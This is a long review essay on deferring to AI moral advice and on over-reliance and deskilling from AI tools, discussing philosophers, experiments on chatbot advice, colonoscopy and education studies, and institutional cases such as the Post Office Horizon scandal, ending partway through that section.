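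Howell thinks there is something wrong with relying on this app that isn't wrong with relying on the map. His puzzle assumes that moral questions have true answers and that some people know them. He also thinks people should sometimes defer about morality. Young children have to, a sociopath often should, and even an ordinary adult usually should if she would otherwise risk doing something wrong. Howell claims only that it would have been better if she had come to know the answer in some other way, which few people would say about directions to a restaurant.

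How odd it seems to defer on a moral question depends on what the person takes from the source. If she accepts that eating meat is wrong because a friend who understands farming and animal biology tells her so, she may be relying only on his knowledge of the facts, which seems harmless. She might instead ask a priest whether to lie when her parents ask if they were good parents. She already believes in honesty and honouring her parents, and wants help weighing the two. Howell finds this somewhat troubling. He is most troubled by someone who adopts a value she never had because the priest says it is correct.

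He finds the same oddity when people defer to their own past beliefs. If a man with amnesia learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie, he should probably believe it again. If he learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him simply to take up that opinion again, even though he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

### What a borrowed moral belief lacks

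In a 2009 article, the philosopher Alison Hills distinguished moral knowledge from moral understanding. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. She asks a reliable friend, who says that it is, and Eleanor believes her friend. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why, or work out whether the same reasons apply to oysters or leather shoes. For Hills, moral understanding consists largely of being able to do such things.

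Hills also thinks that an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat just because her friend told her to, her reason isn't that animals suffer. A driver who follows a navigation app doesn't understand her route either, but she still gets everything she wanted. Hills allows that deferring about morality may sometimes be best, and Eleanor can keep thinking about whether eating meat is wrong after she has taken her friend's word.

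Sarah McGrath presented the oddity of moral deference as a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If these facts are like the facts of geology, some people should know them better than others, and it should be normal to take their word. McGrath considered the explanation that nobody can independently check a moral adviser's record the way people can check a forecaster's. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a rival explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious because it is suspicious to defer to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer.

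Both explanations fit ordinary life better than they fit Google Morals, which by assumption is reliable and is nobody's peer. Howell also points out that someone can check an adviser's judgement on questions she can answer well herself, and then rely on the adviser for others. He thinks that deference seems, if anything, worse when the answer is not in doubt. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun, so a man who had to look this up could easily find a reliable source, but we would still be alarmed that he had to look.

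Howell's own explanation is that needing to defer can reveal a fault in a person's character, and that deferring can create one. A kind woman who sees a manager humiliating a colleague feels bad for the colleague and wants to help, and her belief that somebody should step in is tied to those feelings. A man who gets the same belief from an app may have none of them. He might do the right thing but need the app again next time.

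This accounts for the torture example better than the other explanations, because only someone with a badly defective character would need to ask. But ignoring the app doesn't make the man kinder. If the colleague needs help this afternoon, the man should follow the app's advice and work on his character later.

### When refusing to defer puts other people at risk

Paulina Sliwa defended moral deference in 2012 with ordinary cases in which it seems sensible. *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism* repeats one of them. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's family, which is less wealthy than Tom's, has offered to pay for less than half of it. The couple wonder whether it would be unfair to ask Tom's parents to pay more, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. They seem considerate, and it would be strange to think less of them for asking their friend.

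The friend might help Tom and Sara see for themselves why the request is fair or unfair, and Howell wouldn't count that as deference. But if they are still unsure after hearing the friend's reasons and simply accept the answer, they do defer, and that still seems reasonable.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that people are sometimes obliged to defer. His argument, which he summarises in *Moral Deference*, starts from a duty, other things being equal, to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If asking a moral expert and following the answer would reduce that risk, a person who refuses fails in this duty.

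Suppose Ruth, a headteacher, often has to decide whether to keep a pupil's secret or tell his parents. She makes the right choice 70% of the time and her deputy 90%, their mistakes are independent, and every wrong choice wrongs the pupil. In 100 cases, they disagree 34 times on average, and the deputy is right in 27 of those.

Ruth wrongs 30 pupils if she always follows her own judgement and 10 if she always follows her deputy's. By preferring to make up her own mind, she denies 20 more pupils something they were entitled to, and her understanding of her reasons would hardly console them.

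Enoch's condition that other things are equal matters because some wrongs are worse than others. Suppose the deputy thinks Ruth should tell the parents and Ruth thinks she should keep the secret. The deputy is about 79% likely to be right (27 out of 34). But if wrongly telling the parents would be five times as serious as wrongly keeping the secret, telling them has an expected seriousness of 0.206 × 5 ≈ 1.03, compared with 0.794 × 1 ≈ 0.79 for keeping it. Ruth should keep the secret, even though her deputy is probably right. Like Jill with her three drugs, she needs more confidence before she risks the worse mistake.

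When the two mistakes are about equally serious, though, Enoch's argument seems correct, and it is probably the best argument that someone can be obliged to follow a more reliable source. Ruth owes this duty to her pupils, not to her deputy, and it doesn't extend to choices that could not wrong anyone. The argument also applies only if she has good grounds for thinking that her deputy judges better. She might have such grounds if she has often looked back on their disagreements a year later, when she was calmer and knew how things had turned out, and found that she agreed with the deputy.

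The argument is about what Ruth does, and she can act on her deputy's opinion without sharing it. Howell illustrates this distinction by describing how he can wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view about whether it looks best. He suspects that even acting on someone's word is troubling in moral matters. But Ruth's pupils have more at stake in her decision than anyone has in his choice of shirt.

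Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy, but explains why without treating it as a mistake. He thinks the emotions connected with moral judgement are usually about particular things rather than wrongness in general. Someone who has humiliated his brother with a remark, for example, should feel bad about humiliating him. If he knows only that an app has classified the remark as wrong, he may feel guilty about doing "something wrong", which isn't quite the same. Enoch adds that the unease extends to other kinds of unexplained evidence about morality and to subjects such as art. Howell, similarly, would find it strange to assert that plaid looks great with plaid if he couldn't see it himself.

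Hills and Enoch disagree less than they seem to. Ruth can follow her deputy today because a pupil might suffer otherwise, and then ask the deputy to explain so that she needs less help next time. Their views conflict only if Ruth must choose between protecting this pupil and improving her own understanding, and it is hard to see how she could justify putting her understanding first.

### Software that gives moral advice

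*The artificial moral advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2018) proposes software modelled on the "ideal observer", the philosopher Roderick Firth's term for an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which would apply the same standards for everyone, the software would take account of each user's own principles and values. Suppose a woman wants her donations to do as much good as possible but keeps giving to whichever charity has the saddest advertisement. The software could point out the inconsistency and suggest a charity that fits her principle better.

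Giubilini and Savulescu argue that their adviser would respect and even enhance people's moral autonomy. It also avoids the kind of deference that Howell finds most troubling, since the user does not have to adopt a new value merely because the software recommends it. But the user's own values may be bad. An adviser that accepted any values would help a bigot apply his prejudices more consistently, and its designers could prevent this only by deciding which values to exclude.

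Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, are more concerned with how an adviser gives its advice. They think moral enhancement requires better motives, so a person who simply does what a machine recommends has not improved, and will go back to her old ways if she loses access to it. They distinguish between learning from an authority and learning from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, he is her authority. If he points at the window and she sees the rain, he has only inspired her to find out.

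People can learn by inspiration even from a source that knows nothing. Two colleagues, Rahij and Sonja, have a running joke of telling each other that their new papers get the statistics wrong. One day Rahij makes the joke, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and finds a real mistake. A chatbot could be useful in the same way, whether or not it believes anything. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai therefore favour "Socratic" advisers, which question users instead of telling them what to do.

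They accept that inspiration can teach people only what they have the patience and ability to see for themselves. This is a serious limit when a decision affects others. If, after ten minutes of good questions, Ruth still can't see why she should tell the parents, a Socratic adviser that withheld its verdict would leave her as likely to wrong the pupil as before. The adviser should begin with questions and give its opinion when she asks for it.

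Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worried in 2022 that as software takes over more decisions, people will become worse at judging in general, even if the software is perfect. Aristotle called the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations phronesis, or practical wisdom, and people develop it through practice. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines gets less practice, as does a personnel manager who lets an algorithm sort job applicants. Whether real users' judgement declines in this way is an empirical question.

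They consider the objection that fairer decisions matter more than preserving anyone's judgement. They reply that people value their ability to judge as well as good outcomes, and that society should at least discuss whether fairer outcomes are worth the loss of that ability. This is a good reply for someone planning her own life, who may accept worse results to make her own choices. It is much weaker for the judge, because a defendant has a claim to a fair sentence and shouldn't have to spend an extra year in prison so that the judge can stay in practice.

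Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku propose a compromise called "epistemic heed", designed for a perfect superintelligence. They say people should use their own reason as much as possible and also pay attention to the machine's answer whenever possible. A judge, for example, would decide on a sentence, study the machine's answer and reasoning, and compare that answer with her own before making a final decision. She would tend to follow the machine when it was clearly superior, and could learn from her mistake when they disagreed.

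One might object that working out an answer that a perfect machine can supply is a waste of effort. Tsai and Ku reply that people still walk and jog although there are faster ways to travel, because they care about their health as well as about arriving. This is a fair answer when there is time to spare. But a judge who knew that the machine was perfect would always adopt its sentence, so the compromise keeps her in practice but makes her judgement irrelevant to the result. That might satisfy Eisikovits and Feldman, who care about practice, but not someone who thinks that a human being should make the decision. The judge would also need considerable discipline to keep working out sentences that she expected to discard.

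### How people respond to moral advice from AI

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in the UK testing whether people follow an AI system's moral advice because of its reasons or just because the system recommends something.

In the first experiment, 189 participants read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it could sell for $300 online. Each participant received advice that either always favoured the selfish option or always favoured the altruistic one. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the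 philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but this made no significant difference to their answers.

The 490 participants in the second experiment answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give some people useful advice and others useless advice. When one participant complained about lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The chatbot then gave advice on the dilemma, and participants answered it again. People rated the useless version much lower, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. Selfish advice from either version moved answers about 18 points towards the selfish option. So people may not discount a source's moral advice even after seeing it perform badly.

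The third experiment tested the effect of reasons. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice about their dilemma. One group got sensible reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education. Another got a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral summary of the dilemma. The last group got absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

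A recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option. Going by the reported averages, good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction, a result the researchers had not predicted and advise treating with caution. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer if nothing is obviously wrong with it. Participants largely reported that the AI had not affected their answers.

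The experiment shows that reasons added little, but it doesn't show that people deferred. Anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, and the neutral summary mentioned both prices. A participant who read the bare recommendation might have changed her mind because she thought again about the money. The study also can't rule out that good reasons help a little. Landes and colleagues point to similar results from Krügel and co-workers, who used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others and also found that a justification made advice no more persuasive.

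Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached the opposite conclusion about reasons. In a Moscow laboratory belonging to the bank Sberbank, they gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, many of them about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without hearing other opinions. Another group answered during a video call with six of the researchers' assistants, who posed as participants and all gave the same answers. Two more groups heard a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI system, and for one of them it added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the assistants and the voice gave answers chosen to conflict with accepted moral norms and with the control group's answers.

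The researchers measured how far each group's answers were from the control group's. The average distance was 1.56 when the voice gave only a verdict, 1.23 when it also gave reasons, and 1.12 in the video call. They took a *smaller* distance to mean more conformity, and concluded that an AI system that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does.

This interpretation appears to be backwards. The voice was supposed to disagree with the control group, so people who followed it should have ended up further from the control group's answers, not closer. Unless the researchers misdescribed their measure, the reasons may have made the voice less persuasive. The study is therefore weak evidence against the British result.

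If the Moscow researchers are right, differences in design might explain the disagreement. Their participants heard the voice justify a series of answers and may have come to think it competent, whereas each British participant in the third experiment saw AdviceAI's advice on a single test dilemma. The voice also spoke for longer when it gave reasons, but the British researchers kept their advice to a similar length. The kind of dilemma is a less likely explanation, because Krügel and co-workers also used a dilemma about sacrificing a life and found no effect of reasons.

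Reasons may matter more when people choose an adviser. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values seemed to favour and appealed to those values. Another recommended the same option but appealed to a competing value. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. It might tell someone who cares about her friends to miss a friend's party because she will be a better friend if she doesn't overextend herself.

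When participants chose which adviser to ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one who shared their values but reached the opposite verdict 40% of the time, the one who matched them on both 31%, and the one with the right verdict but the wrong reasons 29%. Perhaps they wanted to hear a different conclusion from someone who shared their values. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire instead of asking, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite verdict.

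These results are compatible with those of Landes, Francis and Everett, because Park and colleagues measured which adviser people chose, not whether its advice changed their minds. In the third British experiment, people rated AdviceAI as more trustworthy when it gave good reasons, but the reasons did not significantly increase its influence on their answers. Good reasons might therefore lead people to return to an adviser without making them think harder about what it recommends.

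Park and colleagues also asked participants which of the advisers, if any, they would use for new, hypothetical tasks, and the preference for the third adviser disappeared. Participants refused all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them in the same situations. They refused to let an adviser act almost as often in personal matters, such as an apology (37%), as in decisions that affected other people, such as screening job applicants (40%).

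## What relying on AI does to a person's own judgement

Eisikovits and Feldman worried that people who let software decide for them would become worse at judging, even if the software never made a mistake. The available experiments mostly test narrower abilities than practical wisdom, such as doing fractions or spotting growths in a bowel. Researchers can at least measure these abilities, but the results are mixed.

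Relying on AI could do three kinds of harm. A radiologist might accept a program's all-clear on a scan although she could have seen the tumour herself, which is called over-reliance or automation bias. She might also get worse at finding tumours without the program, which is called skill loss or deskilling. A trainee who has used the program since her first day might never learn to find tumours herself. A more accurate program wouldn't prevent skill loss or failure to learn, because they do damage whenever the program is unavailable, whereas over-reliance does damage only when the program is wrong.

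### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments on over-reliance on AI, in which 1,372 participants were given puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

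Some participants could open a chatbot beside each puzzle and ask it anything. Without telling them, the researchers had instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the obvious but wrong answer to the others. Study 1 took place in a laboratory and Study 3 took place online. In Study 3, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

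| Puzzles answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Reports of this research give two figures for how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. The first, 79.8%, comes from Study 1. The second, 73.2%, pools all three studies, including participants who had only thirty seconds per puzzle and participants who received incentives and feedback. Both figures cover only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chatbot, which was about half of them. In Study 1, participants therefore followed the chatbot's answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

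Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. But some participants may have reached the same wrong answer themselves. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that occur to people naturally. Someone who already thinks the ball costs ten cents when the chatbot gives that answer has made a mistake without surrendering their judgement. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage, and suggests that the chatbot's wrong answers led people to get about 14 more puzzles wrong in every 100.

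Having a chatbot also made participants more confident. In Study 1, those with a chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without one. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot had given them more wrong answers.

Over-reliance of this kind can be common even where people benefit from a tool overall. The chatbot in Study 1 was right about half the time, so participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If they had used it in the same way, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time (0.143/0.395). Real chatbots are right much more often than that about most things people ask. But an average gain is little help to someone who followed a wrong answer about a drug dose, and the puzzles had no such stakes.

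Payments and feedback helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who had them overruled the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the rest, and followed its right answers slightly more often. But they still got about 19 fewer answers in 100 right with a wrong chatbot than with none, because their unaided accuracy was also much higher. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and feedback together, so their results don't show which mattered. Feedback would be hard to reproduce in ordinary life, where nobody tells users straight away that the chatbot was wrong.

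Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) similarly found that when people looked up information with a chatbot and its first answer was wrong, those who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer. So were users who rated themselves as more familiar with the subject, perhaps because they saw less need to check.

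### Losing a skill

People can over-rely on a tool from the first day they use it, but skill loss takes time, and researchers can detect it only by observing how people perform without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, identifies only one study with direct evidence of skill loss among doctors. The study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by drawing a box on the screen around anything that looks suspicious.

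Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences. If AI caused the fall, it led doctors to miss adenomas in about six more of every hundred patients they examined without it.

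But the study had no control group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed at the centres, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. Three months is also a short time for someone who has performed thousands of colonoscopies to forget how to do one. The doctors might instead have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes over less of the image with AI assistance. A doctor with that habit would miss adenomas she could still recognise if she looked at them, and she might break the habit quickly.

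In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but not the alarm about it. They called the change "skill reallocation", because doctors who no longer have to search every frame for polyps can pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about the polyps they find. The change could be beneficial overall, but the Polish study measured only what the doctors lost. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better studies were needed to establish whether the effect was real.

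Their reply also raises a problem for trials of AI. If doctors who use AI do become worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same doctors' results with and without AI would make the system look better than it is, because part of the difference would come from their poorer unaided work.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. To measure skill, the researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

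| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Three of the experienced doctors found polyps less often than at the start, and three found them more often. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps the loss is temporary and disappears once doctors stop using AI.

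The Norwegian figures are not precise enough to rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase. For that group, the last phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so extra practice could have hidden a loss. The measure also depends on each doctor's own estimate of polyp size.

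A Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish one, since it followed 53 endoscopists for three years while AI was used in some colonoscopies but not others. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that doctors get worse whenever they work partly with AI, but nobody knows how much the good ones would have improved without AI.

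One study found a loss and two did not, and none of them randomly assigned doctors to use AI or to work without it. A hospital has reason to monitor its doctors' unaided results, but it would be premature to tell patients that AI is making their doctors worse.

### Never acquiring the skill

The evidence about learners is better, because researchers have run randomised experiments and tested people without the tool afterwards. Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied roughly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students in that study with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than a control group on maths practice problems, but then 17% worse on an exam without GPT-4.

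Adults can also learn less when they rely on AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those without one, and they did not finish the work significantly faster.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found both effects within a quarter of an hour. They gave 354 American adults a series of fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first twelve problems, some participants had a chatbot that would give the solution if they just typed "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74%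 and 11% in the control group.

This comparison was biased against the chatbot group. Liu and colleagues had excluded everyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But anyone with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers, so the exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the chatbot group. The researchers noticed this and repeated the experiment with 667 people, whom they tested before anyone had a chatbot. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping did not.

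In the repeated experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so we can't conclude from these scores that only asking for answers does harm. The 37 who said they had not used it at all solved 89%, far more than the control group, although the two groups had done much the same thing. These 37 were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the easy test at the start had not revealed it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

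Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half of the laboratories allowed AI and half did not, and proctors watched both. Everyone took a test without AI straight afterwards. Students who had been allowed to use AI while learning scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

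These students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and their pay depended on it. The people doing fractions earned the same however many they got right, so they had little reason to want an explanation. That may be why the two groups used their chatbots differently. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the students who used AI as working with it, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day, but did no better than the control group when they wrote without it a week later. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, so the comparison is weak.

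The subject matter may also make a difference. A student can learn the facts tested about carbon capture by reading a chatbot's explanation, but someone who reads a worked solution to a fraction problem still has to practise the method. Such a difference between subjects would also fit the results from a university course on mathematical proof. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to an AI tutor earlier than 78 others. While only the early group had access, it scored about 2.6 points higher on homework, but it averaged 70 on a midterm exam without AI, compared with 72 for the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

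The evidence on longer-term effects comes from non-randomised research. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for thirty months. The working paper estimates that students who took up AI got higher marks for homework but did worse in closed-book exams and in their entrance examinations. Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't in ways that statistical methods can't fully correct for. Even so, a teacher who saw only the homework would think the students using AI were learning more.

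Some people do learn from using AI while they work. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people analysed a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it unaided. Having had the assistant made nobody's answers worse, and slightly improved those of participants with less education. Contractor and Reyes also mention a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more from a good draft because they can tell what makes it good.

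There is very little evidence about doctors in training. The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway found more polyps with AI, but their later results were not significantly better than their first ones, so they don't seem to have learned much from the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. But the study looked back at the records of only six people, so one gifted trainee could account for the result.

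### When it is reasonable to let a skill go

Many people would gladly accept some of these losses; hardly anyone regrets having forgotten how to find a square root by hand. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilots, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice.

A simple sum supports them. Suppose a radiologist reads 80% of scans correctly before she gets a program and 95% with it. After years of using it, she can read only 60% correctly without it. (This is a fall of a quarter, and the detection rate in the Polish study fell by about a fifth.) If the program is missing for a fraction *m* of her scans, her overall accuracy is

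0.95(1 − *m*) + 0.60*m* = 0.95 − 0.35*m*.

This is better than her original 80% as long as *m* is less than 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. Few hospitals would keep a program that was out of order nearly half the time, so losing even a large part of a skill can be worthwhile.

However, it assumes that she will still be right 95% of the time with the program after she has lost her skill, and some of that accuracy may have come from her skill. Suppose the program alone is right about 90% of scans and, at her best, she caught half of its mistakes. If she can no longer catch any, she is right only 90% of the time with the program. If it is then unavailable for more than a third of her scans (0.10/0.30), she would have been better off never using it. More importantly, five more patients in every hundred get a wrong result even when the program is working. Checking how she copes when it breaks down would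 not reveal these extra errors.

The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. If the program tends to fail in emergencies, when a mistake is three times as serious, the 20 correct readings per hundred that the doctor loses without it count as 60. She still gains only 15 per hundred when she has it, so the limit falls from 43% to 20%.

The radiologist could use the program and still stay in practice, so it is also odd to compare relying on it only with never having had it. Suppose she reads one scan in twenty without it, and this is enough to keep her unaided accuracy at 80%. While the program is available, she gets about 0.75 fewer readings right per hundred, because she does worse on the practice scans than she would have done with the program. When it is unavailable, she gets 20 more right per hundred than she would have without the practice. Judged by accuracy alone, the practice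 is worthwhile if the program is unavailable more than about 3.6% of the time. If the program is almost always available, the practice isn't worthwhile unless it also helps her catch the program's mistakes. She could avoid most of the loss in accuracy by reading a scan herself first and then looking at the program's answer before she reports the result, though this would take more time.

The radiologist in the example also learned to read scans before the program arrived. Someone who trains with it from the start may never read 80% of scans correctly on her own. If she could read only 40% correctly, she would have done better with the old training whenever the program was unavailable for more than 27% of scans. She would also have little to teach anyone else. The first generation to use a program can rely on skills it acquired without one, so an experiment on that generation may make reliance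 look safer than it will be for later generations.

Counting only correct answers leaves out other reasons people sometimes have to judge for themselves. These reasons are weak for a medical scan, since the patient wants to know whether she has a tumour and doesn't much care who spots it. They are stronger for someone choosing a career or deciding how to treat a friend. Mill thought that people develop their judgement by using it. Someone who stopped using it in such matters would lose something important, and having the program available 99% of the time would not make up for that loss.

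### Remedies that researchers have tested

A person who wants to keep using AI can try to protect her judgement by answering before she sees its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods: making people wait for the AI's suggestion, and showing it only if they asked. In an experiment with 199 participants, the three methods taken together reduced over-reliance, compared with showing people a suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The methods also did more for people who enjoy thinking hard, who probably needed the help least.

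In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This helps only if the AI is wrong often enough. A driver who overrules a better navigation app at random gets more trips wrong, and a radiologist who sticks to her first answer out of pride will do no better. By contrast, the incentives and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third study led people to reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones.

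Trying a problem before seeing AI's explanation looks more promising for learners. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar and colleagues had adults practise mathematics problems and showed some of them GPT-4's explanations. People learned more from the explanations than from seeing only the correct answer, and the explanations helped most when people had attempted the problem first. A failed attempt is useful here because it shows the learner which step she needs explained.

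Changing what the chatbot will do also helps. Besides the unrestricted version, Bastani and colleagues tested a tutor that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, this tutor largely removed the harm to students' later unaided work. This is stronger evidence for hints than the fractions experiment, because the researchers decided which students got the tutor. A student can ask an ordinary chatbot for hints only, but she then has to keep herself from asking for the answer, even when she is tired.

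The usual suggestion for people who already have a skill is to practise regularly with the tool switched off. In the two letters about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend this for trainees, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors in general. The advice is plausible because people keep most skills by using them, but neither letter reports a trial, and nobody yet knows whether an endoscopist needs one unaided day a month or one a week. Van de Sande and colleagues also recommend recording doctors' results with and without AI separately. An endoscopist who did this could see whether her unaided detection rate was falling, but with a few dozen patients a month, she would need a long time to distinguish a real decline from chance.

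## When institutions and whole populations rely on one automated source

An endoscopist who relies too heavily on a program puts her own patients at risk. When an institution presumes that a program is right, the same mistake can affect thousands of people, who may have to prove the program wrong before anyone will listen to them. The British Post Office and the Australian government both presumed that a program was right, with disastrous results.

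The Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software, and the Australian scheme known as Robodebt relied mainly on dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income. Neither used modern AI. Official inquiries have examined both, and their findings concern how officials treated the output as much as how the computers produced it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, recorded their transactions on it, and it calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many who could not explain the shortfall.

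The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. That is a rise from about 8 a year to more than 50. No single court could have noticed this rise, but the Post Office might have asked why so many more of its subpostmasters were being convicted.

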